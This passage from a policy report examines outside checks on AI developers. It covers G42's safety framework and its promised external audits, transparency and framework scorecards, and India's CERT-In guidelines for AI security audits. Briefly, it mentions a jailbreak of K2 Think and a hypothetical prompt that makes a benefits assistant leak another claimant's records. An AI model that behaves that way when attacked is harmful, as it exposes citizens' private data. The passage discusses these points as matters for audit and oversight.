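A governance board oversees all this. At the launch, its four members were G42's chief responsible AI officer, general counsel, head of technology risk and head of responsible AI. G42 also promised internal governance audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) defines internal audit as a management function that gives independent assurance by reporting directly to the board of directors. The governance board can't fill that role because it runs the procedures that an auditor would examine. An internal auditor could fill it, but would still work for G42 and would therefore be a first party in ISO/IEC's terms.

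In the summary, G42 promises to publish the framework and a yearly transparency report, and to share threat intelligence with industry partners. The summary doesn't mention the external review.

### The commitments G42 made in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, G42 agreed to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 companies that made this commitment, including Mistral. The Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi research institute that makes the Falcon models, also signed. G42 met the deadline, launching its framework on 6 February, as Cabral (2025) reported in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*.

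The Seoul text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives outsiders only a small part. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate" and adopt current best practices, which include external red teaming. They should also explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess three things:

- the risks of the company's models
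- whether its framework is adequate
- whether it follows the framework

A company could meet the Seoul commitment on outside involvement by explaining that no outsider was involved, so G42's promise of a yearly external review goes further than what it signed there. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in May 2025. They name only Anthropic and G42 as having already committed to outside reviews of compliance.

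The Seoul commitments also let a company withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or give away too many commercial secrets. The company should still share the details with "trusted actors", including its home government. G42's home government is the UAE, whose national security adviser chairs G42. A confidential report to the government might therefore never reach anyone independent of the company.

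### Checking the policy and testing the model

If the framework applies to K2 Think, a compliance reviewer would ask whether G42 tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons before release, what level of safeguards it chose and who approved the decision. Because anyone can download K2 Think's weights, the reviewer would expect a record assigning the model level 1 safeguards against theft. G42 would pass the review if that record exists and the tests took place.

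Someone testing the model would instead try to get it to help with a biological weapon. Such a test can easily give a different result from a review of whether the company followed its policy. Adversa AI defeated K2 Think's safeguards, yet G42 may have followed every clause of its policy. A company could also ignore its policy and still, by luck, release a harmless model.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish both from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the policy would keep people safe if the company followed it. For example, an adequacy reviewer might ask how live monitoring would help with a model that people run on their own computers. G42's promise of reviews "to ensure compliance" covers neither adequacy nor a yearly outside test of a model. The nearest thing to such a test is the external red teaming in the Seoul commitments, which has no fixed schedule and no requirement to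 publish the results.

A compliance review can still be useful. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and sometimes told auditors about problems they had kept from senior managers. G42 already has an anonymous hotline, run by an outside company, for employees to report concerns about AI. A reviewer who could read those reports would have a good idea of what to investigate.

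The value of the review depends on how G42 arranges it. In the cheapest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm compares the policy with documents such as organisation charts, on no fixed schedule, and the company publicly acknowledges the review. In the most thorough version, the firm and technical specialists review the company every 12 months by reading internal reports, interviewing staff and inspecting its systems. The company publishes a summary and delays certain releases until it complies in key areas.

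Homewood and colleagues recommend a yearly schedule for the thorough version of such a review. But in its summary and its October report, G42 doesn't specify what evidence the reviewer would see, whether a bad result would delay a release, whether anyone outside the company would see the findings, or who would choose and pay the reviewer. Presumably G42 would do this itself, as the industrial plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors before Duflo and colleagues' trial.

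### What G42 reported eight months later

In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), G42 calls the external reviews "annual external governance audits" and still describes them in the future tense. It says the following pages give further details of the audit process. Those pages contain a diagram whose auditing box mentions documentation and assessments "as needed", and a statement that efforts to incorporate external audits are under way. External auditing also appears in a list of 23 initiatives, some of which G42 had yet to start. The report names no auditor and gives no audit date, scope or findings.

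G42 may still have commissioned a review privately, and none was due yet in October 2025. The first yearly review was due by February 2026 if the year is counted from the launch, or by February 2027 if G42 counts from the last phase of its rollout plan, which begins after 12 months and includes "external collaboration". G42 intends to update the transparency report every year, and a later edition would be the natural place to name the reviewer.

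The governance board has become a committee for frontier models and sensitive uses, which appears in the report under two different names. It approves the riskiest uses of AI and also verifies that they comply with G42's rules, so its members may be checking their own decisions. A separate review committee can recommend changes to a project or, in extreme cases, stop it. G42 describes this second committee as "an independent evaluation body for all G42 companies", and it may well be independent of the team that built a product, but it isn't independent of G42.

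G42 uses the word in a similar way for two public leaderboards. One, developed by its health company, M42, tests medical models on subjects such as ethics and clinical safety. The other, AraGen, ranks models on how well they write in Arabic, using a scoring method that G42 designed and that includes harmlessness among its six criteria. Buyers can use both to compare models from different companies, and tests in Arabic are badly needed. But G42 also develops Arabic models, so it has an interest in how AraGen works.

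The report includes few results. G42 says that 92 percent of its full-time employees have completed basic AI training, but it gives no safety scores for its models. It also doesn't say how many projects the committees have changed or stopped. That number would be good evidence that the system works, and publishing it would reveal no commercial secrets.

G42 also plans to align with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It commits only to alignment, which doesn't require certification. Certification by an outside body would be evidence of an external audit, but it would cover G42's management and not the behaviour of its models, much like the certification that LNE offers in France.

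### Whether an adviser can become the auditor

G42 developed the framework with help from METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Few organisations know more about such frameworks, so both would be obvious candidates to review G42, but they would be reviewing a framework they had helped to write.

Financial auditors have long faced this problem, which they call self-review. An accountant who designed a company's payment system is less likely to notice or report its flaws. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Among other things, it bars a listed company's auditor from keeping the company's books, designing its financial systems or running its internal audit. The auditor can still provide some other services, such as tax advice, if the directors on the company's audit committee approve them in advance.

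METR and SaferAI shouldn't judge whether G42's framework is adequate, because they could be judging their own advice, such as where to put a threshold. The conflict is smaller in a compliance review, where the main question is what G42's staff did. But a reviewer may still find that a clause is too vague to check, as level 4 seems to be, and an adviser might be reluctant to criticise wording it had approved.

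Homewood and colleagues, who include staff of METR and SaferAI, see a conflict of interest when a reviewer also provides the company with other services, such as consulting or model evaluations. They recommend choosing a reviewer that doesn't sell the company any of these. This addresses the financial conflict, and METR already refuses donations from AI companies, but people can be attached to their own advice even if they gave it for free. SaferAI also scores companies' published frameworks, including G42's.

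One alternative reviewer is the Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi, which G42, Microsoft and MBZUAI founded. G42 expects it to become one of the world's largest institutes for research on responsible AI, and writes that it is independent of its founders. It would still be a poor choice to review K2 Think, because two of its founders developed the model.

Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly for their experience of compliance reviews and their handling of secrets, but poorly for their knowledge of AI. They rate organisations like METR high on knowledge of AI and low on experience of compliance reviews, so they suggest combining the two kinds of reviewer. G42 could hire an accounting firm together with an evaluator that had no part in writing the framework, after checking that the firm doesn't also sell consulting to G42. Even then, the reviewers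 might go easy on G42 to keep a large client, or to win work from Abu Dhabi's government and its investment funds.

A permanent ban on advisers acting as reviewers would be hard to sustain with so few qualified people. A more practical rule would bar advisers from all adequacy reviews but let them review compliance after a gap of perhaps two years, if the published findings disclosed their earlier role.

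### Which of the UAE's models the framework covers

Neither G42's summary nor its October report lists the models the framework applies to. G42 keeps an internal register of every model it develops, from the design stage onward. Jais should be on it, since G42 reports that one of its training programmes added 14 billion Arabic tokens and two Gulf dialects to the model.

It is less clear whether G42's policy covers K2 Think. The transparency report came out a month after the model and doesn't mention it. G42 developed K2 Think jointly with MBZUAI, which isn't among the 16 organisations that signed in Seoul, and the second version uses the university's own base model. If MBZUAI decides on testing and release, G42's policy may not bind the university.

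The framework may also impose few requirements on models like Jais and K2 Think. The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and neither of these does. A yearly review might find that every G42 model belonged at level 1, and the most useful check would then be how G42 had reached that conclusion. G42's general risk assessments cover the more likely harms from an Arabic model, such as bad medical advice in a Gulf dialect, so a reviewer who looked only at the frontier framework wouldn't examine those harms.

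G42's framework doesn't cover Falcon, whose developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, is a separate organisation that signed the Seoul commitments itself. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, showed the institute and Mistral among six signatories that still had none in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

Najwa Aaraj, the institute's chief executive, said at the time of the Seoul summit that the institute was committed to releasing its language models openly. Outsiders can therefore test Falcon without an invitation, including with white-box methods. But without a framework, a compliance reviewer has no policy to check, and a tester who found that Falcon gave some help with a cyberattack would have no published threshold to compare the result with.

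### Who could require an audit

G42 writes in its report that the UAE's AI ministry is responsible for overseeing AI. The national documents it lists are a strategy, a charter, and several sets of principles and guidelines. G42 doesn't cite any power that would let the ministry order an audit, choose the auditor or see the findings. Such a power would help, but the ministry would be using it on a company with close ties to the state.

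The United States has more obvious leverage, because G42 needs its permission to buy advanced American chips. G42 has announced a separate assurance scheme for its computing infrastructure, which it hopes other members of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, will copy. According to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, the scheme will verify where the chips are, who physically controls them and whether their use is authorised. It will use cryptography to track this continuously instead of through periodic audits. One purpose is to provide the assurance the US requires when it approves exports.

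G42 is evidently willing to let outsiders check what it does when a supplier insists. But the scheme concerns hardware, and an authorised customer could use a properly located chip to run a model with no safeguards. The US could make outside tests of G42's models a condition of future chip exports and insist on approving the tester.

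## Scorecards built from what companies publish

G42 has promised a yearly external review, but there is no public sign that one has taken place. Anyone can still score the promise itself. An assessor writes a list of questions, looks for the answers in what the company has published, and adds up the points. The company doesn't have to agree to this, pay for it or provide a model. Every other way of examining a lab needs some access, even if only to a public chat window.

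### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford in 2023, measures how much AI companies disclose about their main models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover how people use it after release.

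Seven companies sent in reports answering the questions. Mistral and five others didn't, so the researchers compiled their reports from websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent also searched these kinds of sources. On average, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. "Not disclosed" can therefore mean that the search missed published information. To catch such errors, the researchers sent every company its draft scores and gave it a week to respond. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time.

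The average total was 41. IBM came first with 95, and Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. Mistral's flagship at the time, Mistral Medium 3, got 18. It earned nothing on data and computing power, 6 points on the model and 12 on its use. Mistral had scored 37 points more in 2024, when it submitted its own report. But 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025 and only nine were unchanged, so the fall doesn't show how much Mistral's openness declined.

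Four indicators bear most directly on safety testing:

- whether the developer published the results of its own risk tests when it released the model
- whether it published the code and prompts that would let others repeat those tests
- which outsiders evaluated the model before release
- how many outside parties the developer hired to evaluate risks

Mistral scored zero on all four.

### How one indicator works

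To earn the point for outside evaluation before release, a developer has to name the evaluators, describe the terms, including any control it has over the results, and disclose any payments. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, gives an example answer in which a developer names METR, explains that METR decides what to publish after letting the developer review it, and states that there was no payment. The scorers found no such information about Medium 3, so Mistral did not get the point.

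A developer can also earn this point by stating that nobody outside the company evaluated the model, so the point shows only that the developer disclosed whether an outside evaluation took place. Mistral's zero therefore doesn't establish that no outsider tested Medium 3. The "vetted partners" and "state authorities" that tried Large 4 wouldn't earn Mistral the point, because Mistral hasn't named them.

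Oddly, Mistral's ban on vulnerability testing earned it three points under the same rule, a sixth of its total. The scorers concluded from the ban that the company had no reward scheme for finding flaws, no procedure for reporting them and no legal protection for good-faith testers, and they gave it credit for making this clear.

### SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks

SaferAI, one of the two organisations that helped G42 write its framework, also grades such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the 12 companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. It uses 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. On each criterion, a company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. Zero means that the framework doesn't mention the subject, and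 50 percent means that it gives decent information with important gaps. Firm commitments, such as "we will", score higher than tentative wording, such as "we may consider".

The paper's 2026 revision gives these results for the two leaders and three developers outside the frontier group:

| Developer | Overall | Internal audit | External audit | Board committee for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
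| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% or 75% | 90% |
| G42 (UAE) | 24% | 10%, 25% or 50% | 90% | 0% |
| Naver (South Korea) | 10% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Cohere (Canada) | 8% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The median score was 18 percent. These marks are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. A company that copied the best passage on every criterion from the other frameworks would still get only 51 percent.

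Independent oversight was especially weak. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior officer dedicated to risk. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic has since agreed that it can't veto METR's reports, so a company can do more in practice than its framework promises.

A framework with a low total score can still contain useful passages that a lab writing its first framework could borrow. Naver got 90 percent for promising to repeat its tests every three months, or sooner if a model's performance increases sixfold. Cohere got the highest mark of all for explaining how it decides which risks matter most.

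### Grading a framework one helped to write

Everyone who wrote the paper worked at SaferAI at the time. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42, whose framework ranked third of the 12, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's.

SaferAI's advice could have helped G42 even without lenient grading. The criteria come from an earlier paper on risk management, and three of its authors were also graders. If SaferAI gave G42 the advice it gives everyone, G42's framework would contain what SaferAI looks for, and even a fair grader would score it highly. The paper discloses no such help for Naver or Cohere.

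The paper also gives some inconsistent grades, with three different marks for G42's internal audit and two for OpenAI's external audit. This matters little for the ranking, because each audit criterion makes up 2.5 percent of the total. Moving G42 from 10 to 50 percent on internal audit adds one percentage point to its total. Even with no credit for its promise of external audits, G42 would score about 22 percent, slightly ahead of Meta's 21.

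Readers can check the grades because Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 marks. It would still have been better for someone outside SaferAI to grade G42, which would have meant marking one fairly short document against 65 criteria. Stanford's index had a smaller conflict of this kind, because Kevin Klyman, one of its authors, took a job at Google, which the index scores. Wan and colleagues say that the scores were final by then and that he had no further part in the project.

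### Whether the scores reward writing

The main objection to both scorecards is that they reward good documents, which a company can produce without making its models any safer. G42 got 90 percent for external audits although it hasn't publicly named an auditor. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company that promises outside audits could choose auditors who lack expertise or independence and still get the same mark.

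Under Stanford CRFM's scoring rules for its transparency index, a developer can earn the point on at least 25 of the 100 indicators by stating that it lacks the policy, safeguard or tester the indicator covers. A lab that took no precautions could therefore beat Mistral's 18 points by admitting it. This is consistent with measuring transparency, but anyone who reads the total as a safety score will be badly misled.

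SaferAI's criteria also reflect a view of which risks matter. Cohere's framework excludes radiological and nuclear risks and models that copy themselves, because it considers the research on them immature. SaferAI gave that explanation 10 percent. Cohere may be wrong, but its low mark partly reflects a disagreement about risk. A lab whose models are well behind the frontier also has a better case than OpenAI for leaving out some of these risks.

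A related complaint is that small labs publish less because they have fewer people to write. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report. Companies that took part had four to six weeks to do so, and then gained almost ten points on average by discussing their draft scores with the researchers. A lab without a policy team would struggle to do that. Stelling and colleagues graded only frameworks, partly because large companies publish so much more than small ones.

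But staff numbers don't explain most of the results. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company far smaller than Google or Meta, scored 66 on the transparency index and beat both. Writer, another much smaller company, was also in the top three. The 25 admissions would take a small lab little work, since each needs only a sentence or two.

Defenders of the scorecards reply that outsiders can't check a practice nobody has published. If Mistral had an excellent red team but never mentioned it, a welfare office choosing a model couldn't take it into account. A written commitment also gives outsiders something to hold the company to, and it let them see that xAI had broken its word. In California, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million.

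This is a good argument for publishing more, but a low score still isn't evidence of danger. A buyer should ask Mistral about each of its four zeros before signing a contract, and should also follow up on high marks, such as G42's for external audits.

### Whether companies respond

One aim of the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was to encourage developers to share more information. The best evidence that this worked comes from 2024, when companies first submitted their own reports. According to Wan and colleagues, every company returning from the first edition disclosed something new, and companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. For Aleph Alpha, a German developer, new information accounted for about half its points. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

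Some of this progress did not last. Half as many companies submitted reports in 2025 as in 2024, and the average score fell from 58 to 41, although stricter questions explain some of the drop. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, but did not disclose a figure in 2025. The evidence that the index influenced companies comes from the people who run it, and they had no comparison group of similar companies that the index did not cover.

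Mistral has disclosed more about Large 4 than it did about Medium 3, including the model's size and the number of chips used to train it. Disclosing the chip count and releasing the weights would probably earn Mistral points on the index. But it could hardly have hidden the size of a model that anyone can download, and there is no public evidence that the index influenced the change.

Two companies revised their safety frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, and both lost marks. xAI dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw its decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

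### The labs that neither scorecard grades

Neither scorecard grades Sarvam, MBZUAI, the Technology Innovation Institute, LG AI Research, SK Telecom or Upstage. Only SaferAI grades G42 and Naver, and only Stanford grades Mistral.

The rules for inclusion explain some of these gaps. Stanford's index leaves out universities and non-profits, on the grounds that they work differently from companies. This excludes MBZUAI, which published the training data and code of K2 Think and might well have scored higher than most companies on those indicators. SaferAI grades only published frameworks. Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute promised frameworks in Seoul but hadn't published them, so they have no grade, while Cohere published its framework as promised and came last. Giving a zero to companies that haven't published a promised framework would remove the advantage of not publishing.

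The indicators and criteria are public, so a government can apply them to its lab without waiting for either team to add it. India could ask Sarvam which outsiders had tested a particular version of its model, and on what terms. Stanford's indicator on outside evaluation would cover payment and control of the results, but not the choice of testers or their access. If nobody had tested the model, saying so would be an acceptable answer for a scorecard, but the government would have good reason to arrange a test before using it.

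## India's guidelines for AI security audits

An Indian government office that wants an outside check of its language model can hire a private auditing firm approved by CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency. On 4 November 2026, CERT-In issued its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Auditing Guidelines, which set out a procedure for these audits. The guidelines cover government bodies and private companies in every sector, so they could apply both to a sovereign lab's hosted chatbot and to a ministry that runs the lab's model on its own servers. It is unclear whether anyone is required to follow them.

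### From risk tier to audit

The organisation first classifies each of its AI systems as low, moderate, high or critical risk. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) lists the main factors:

- how severe a security incident would be
- how far the system makes decisions by itself
- how sensitive the data is, how much of it there is and how exposed it is
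- whether the organisation could recover the data or reverse what happened to it

The tier determines how deep, frequent and independent the audit should be. It also affects how much documentation the organisation needs and how closely people must supervise the system. Press reports don't mention a formula for combining the factors or anyone who checks the resulting tier. An organisation that classifies its own system has an incentive to prefer a lower tier.

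The audit covers the same nine domains at every tier. They include governance and accountability, data handling from collection to deletion, data quality and privacy, model risk management, bias and fairness, and explainability. Bias is an unusual subject for a cybersecurity agency, but CERT-In explains that AI governance "cannot be addressed solely through ethical principles or conventional cybersecurity controls".

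CERT-In also wants companies to keep records that let someone trace and independently verify training data, configurations, prompts and changes throughout a system's life. Those records would give an auditor much of the access that outsiders rarely get. A ministry using another organisation's model can document its own prompts and settings, but only the developer can document the training data. The ministry would need to secure the developer's documentation in the purchase contract, while it still has bargaining power.

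The press reports don't mention whether an auditor gets the model's weights or only a chat window. This matters less for an open-weight model, because the auditor can download the weights. For a closed model, the auditor and the client would have to agree on access, and the developer might refuse.

Organisations must keep logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of all the system's components. An assistant may pass a question to a model, which then looks something up in a database. If the database's clock is five minutes fast, an investigator may be unable to tell which question caused which lookup. Because the logs need to be kept for only 180 days, an auditor who comes once a year could find that those from the first six months no longer exist.

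Audit frequency depends on the tier, though the reports give no intervals. CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025), its general rules for security audits, call for a full audit of an organisation's computer systems at least once a year. The Indian law firm JSA (2026) describes a later CERT-In blueprint that encourages continuous audits by approved firms. Yearly audits are infrequent for a language model, which the developer may replace several times between them.

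Security incidents have a much shorter deadline. Government bodies and companies must report any AI-related incident to CERT-In within six hours. That is enough time to report that an assistant has leaked claimants' records, but seldom enough to find out why. A wrong answer about the pension age probably wouldn't count as a security incident, even if thousands of people received it.

### Grading and fixing faults

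Under the 2025 rules, auditors grade each fault with two scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw. Press reports mention no separate scale for AI, so auditors may well use these two for AI faults too.

Scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) work well for some faults in a language model and badly for others. If anyone on the internet can type a prompt that makes a benefits assistant reveal claimants' bank details, the fault would typically score 7.5 under CVSS version 3.1, which counts as high. If the assistant tells a widow the wrong pension age, the score is zero, because CVSS measures damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the wrong answer doesn't leak data, alter records or take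 the service offline. An auditor could argue that false information is a small loss of integrity, which would raise the score to 5.3, but another auditor could reasonably disagree.

CVSS also does not account for the error rate. An assistant that gets the pension age wrong once in 10,000 answers would receive the same score as one that gets it wrong half the time. EPSS is even less useful here because it covers only software flaws in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which will never include a model's mistake about pensions.

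The auditor finishes by confirming in a closure report that the client has dealt with every finding. For a software flaw, the auditor can check the repair by repeating the attack. For the wrong pension age, the auditor would need a fresh sample of differently worded questions, and the client would have to decide beforehand what error rate it could accept.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The private firms on CERT-In's list, called empanelled auditors, agree to CERT-In's conditions and sign commercial contracts with their clients. A client normally chooses and pays its own auditor, as the industrial plants in Gujarat did before Duflo and colleagues' trial.

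Lawrbit's *Comprehensive Guidelines for Cybersecurity Audits* distinguishes organisations that volunteer for an audit from those whose regulator, such as the central bank or the securities regulator, requires one. For auditors, CERT-In's approval is only a minimum qualification. It was the first criterion when India's telecoms regulator compared bidders in November 2025, and all 29 firms in TRAI (2025) met it.

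The client must also check individual auditors' credentials against the information CERT-In publishes about each firm, and refuse freelancers and last-minute replacements, according to Mondaq's *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines*. This prevents a well-known firm from winning the contract and then sending beginners to do the work.

The independence rules aim to keep firms from auditing their own work and clients from paying for a good result. CERT-In considers it a conflict of interest for a firm to audit security controls it installed, or to both audit and repair a system. Firms must disclose and manage such conflicts. AZB & Partners (2025), another law firm, explains that payment must not depend on the audit's outcome or on the approval of a closure report.

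This payment rule removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but a firm that is paid in full for a harsh report may still lose the next contract. For important or widely used applications, CERT-In wants contracts of two to three years. A long contract lets an auditor deliver bad news in the first year without immediately having to compete for the work again, though it also makes the renewal more valuable. The contract must let the client stop the audit and switch firms if it doubts the auditor's credibility. Clients need that right in case an auditor is incompetent, but they might be tempted to use it against a strict one.

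The client receives the auditor's report. CERT-In can legally demand information from companies, so it could presumably ask for a copy. Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* lists both transparency and confidentiality among the basic principles of these audits. But a non-disclosure agreement keeps the findings from the public unless someone authorises their release, so a citizen who relies on a benefits assistant would not, by default, learn whether it had passed its audit.

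In Gujarat, part of the remedy was to have an independent agency repeat a sample of the auditors' readings. CERT-In could similarly have a second firm retest a few randomly chosen audited systems each year. But CERT-In belongs to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which also runs the programme that funds India's sovereign models, so it would have a conflict of interest in having those models retested.

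CERT-In's 2025 guidelines include a section on the consequences for firms that break the rules or the terms of their approval. The most serious is probably removal from the list of approved firms, since government clients such as the telecoms regulator won't hire a firm without CERT-In's approval. But a firm can only be penalized for poor work if someone notices it. If an auditor misses an open network port, the mistake may come to light when an attacker uses the port. A bad answer in Santali that an auditor misses may never be discovered, because the person who received it probably won't know it was wrong.

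### Whether security firms can judge a model's behaviour

AI is a small part of what the empanelled firms do. Mondaq's *What Do CERT-In's Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines 2025 Mean for Your Business* lists 16 kinds of specialised audit, one of which covers AI systems. Most of the others concern networks, devices, applications or buildings.

Government contracts require much the same skills. AAA Technologies (2026), an empanelled firm, published the terms of a government order that calls for expertise in auditing an application and its infrastructure. The order names standards from bodies such as OWASP and NIST. Both bodies have published guidance on AI, but a firm can have years of experience with their other standards without ever having tested a language model.

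Much of ordinary security testing carries over to AI systems. Security testers know how to find a login that should have expired, or a database that accepts whatever the model sends it without checking. They are also used to thinking like an attacker, which helps with jailbreaks, as Adversa AI's attack on K2 Think showed. CERT-In's 2025 list includes an audit of the "AI bill of materials", an inventory of a system's models, data and software, similar to the software inventories that security firms already check.

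Judging whether an answer about widows' pensions is correct takes different knowledge, as does measuring whether an assistant treats two castes differently. To measure caste bias, a tester might write several hundred pairs of questions that differ only in the surname, then check whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. Few network engineers have done this. The rule against freelancers makes the missing expertise harder to add, since a firm can't bring in a Santali speaker or a retired welfare officer for two weeks. It would have to employ such people, or the client would have to lend its own officials, who may be reluctant to find fault with their department's new service.

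The government has started training cybersecurity professionals in AI security through a new certification, CSPAI, according to *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (ANI, 2026). In the same period, 1,470 people from 345 organisations took part in cybersecurity exercises. The exercises show that India can train people on a large scale, but a course in AI security won't teach them other subjects, such as the rules for a housing grant.

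CERT-In is also building its own expertise. *CERT-In AI War Room* (राज, 2026) reports that the agency opened an "AI war room" in July 2026 to examine weaknesses in advanced foreign models. The same staff could in principle examine Indian models, or check the empanelled firms' work on them, but testing Indian models falls more naturally to the country's AI safety institute.

### A hypothetical benefits assistant

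In a hypothetical case, a state government puts an Indian-built language model on its website to answer questions about pensions, rations and housing grants in ten languages. If citizens log in, the assistant reads their records to explain, for example, why a payment is late. It can't approve, change or stop a payment.

This system seems to belong in the high tier. It holds sensitive data on many poor people, it is open to the internet, and nobody can take back a leaked bank account number. Its low autonomy keeps it out of the critical tier. If the state later let it suspend payments that looked fraudulent, the critical tier would fit better.

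Without the login, the assistant would probably count as moderate or even low risk, because two of the four main factors concern data and it would no longer hold any records. But it could still mislead just as many people about the pension age. The tiers are therefore a poor guide to how much harm the assistant could do in ordinary use, though they are a reasonable guide to how much damage an attacker could do.

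In the version with the login, an empanelled firm would probably find some faults and miss others:

| Hypothetical fault | Would the audit find it? |
|---|---|
| A prompt makes the assistant reveal another person's record | Very likely; this resembles an ordinary attack on a website |
| A former contractor can still edit the assistant's hidden instructions | Very likely; auditors routinely check who has access |
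| Nobody can show what data the developer used for training | Likely, because CERT-In asks for traceable data |
| The assistant gives vaguer answers to people with Muslim surnames | Possibly; bias is one of the nine domains, but the firm must know how to test for it |
| The assistant misunderstands a common Santali word for "widow" | Unlikely, unless a tester speaks Santali |
| The assistant quotes last year's pension rate | Unlikely, unless a welfare official checks the answers |

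The last fault also shows a problem with timing. If the auditor finishes in March and the state raises the pension in April, the assistant could quote the old rate until the next yearly audit. The state could fix this fairly cheaply by keeping a few hundred questions with correct answers, then updating and rerunning them whenever a rule changes. A welfare department can do that without an empanelled auditor. The auditor would confirm that the department runs the test and acts on the result.

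The state would also have to decide whom the audit covers. CERT-In defines the audited organisation as the one that owns or operates the system, which here is the state government, so the developer would mostly appear as a supplier. The assistant could therefore pass its audit without anyone examining how the developer trained the model or tested it before release. If five states bought the same model, five auditors might each check the website around it without looking closely at the model.

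### The same rules for startups

India's guidelines set the same requirements for high-risk and critical systems at startups as at larger companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). By contrast, the main duties in California's and New York's laws do not apply to smaller developers.

There is a good argument for CERT-In's approach, since leaked bank details harm a person just as much when the company responsible has only 20 employees. Many sovereign labs are also young companies, so exempting startups could leave out the developers whose models the government is putting into public services.

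Audits would burden small companies more than large ones. A hypothetical fee of 2 million rupees would take 4 percent of the income of a startup earning 50 million rupees a year, but only 0.02 percent of the income of a company earning 10 billion. The startup would also have to store the logs, document its training data and find someone to answer the auditor's questions. In a company of 20 people, that may be the same engineer who has to fix the faults. Some startups would avoid government work as a result, leaving the state with fewer suppliers.

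Governments could help small developers without lowering the standard. The state government in the hypothetical case could pay for the audit, since it is the operator and its citizens bear the risk. India could also set aside part of the grants it gives developers. Even ten audits at 2 million rupees each would use less than 1 percent of the support Sarvam receives. The five states that bought the same model could also share one thorough audit of it and pay separately only for checks on their own websites. Any of these would be better than asking a small company to pay for everything, and the first two would also prevent the developer from controlling the payment.

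### Guidelines without a law behind them

It is unclear whether anyone will have to commission these audits. Hindustan Times reports that CERT-In's document doesn't specify its legal basis, the date it takes effect or the consequences for organisations that ignore it. Press coverage that uses words like "must" may therefore overstate the obligation.

The 2025 audit rules have a firmer legal basis. CERT-In issued them under section 70B of the Information Technology Act 2000 and declared them binding on empanelled auditors and on the audited organisations that the law covers. The same section lets the agency demand information and give directions, and makes refusal punishable. CERT-In could presumably use this power for AI audits too, if it said so. The six-hour deadline and the 180 days of logs already have this backing because both appear in CERT-In's April 2022 directions under section 70B.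 The legal force of the tiers and the nine domains is in doubt.

The November 2026 guidelines also fit awkwardly with national policy. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, 2026) explains that India has no general AI law. Its national policy is the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the electronics ministry published in November 2025. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, describes seven principles, called sutras, and includes "innovation over restraint" among the key points. It also lists the new institutions the ministry recommended, including a governance group, an expert committee and the AI safety institute.

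Both documents cover fairness and accountability. Under the voluntary policy, a developer can endorse fairness in a sentence on its website, whereas under CERT-In's procedure an outside auditor would look for evidence of it. The procedure is therefore a useful addition to the policy, though perhaps an unwelcome one to developers who liked the policy's light demands.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can answer that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and that a country still building its first large models has more to lose from caution than one that already leads. These are fair arguments against rules on training models, but they are much weaker for a benefits assistant, because the state is the customer and already decides what it will accept.

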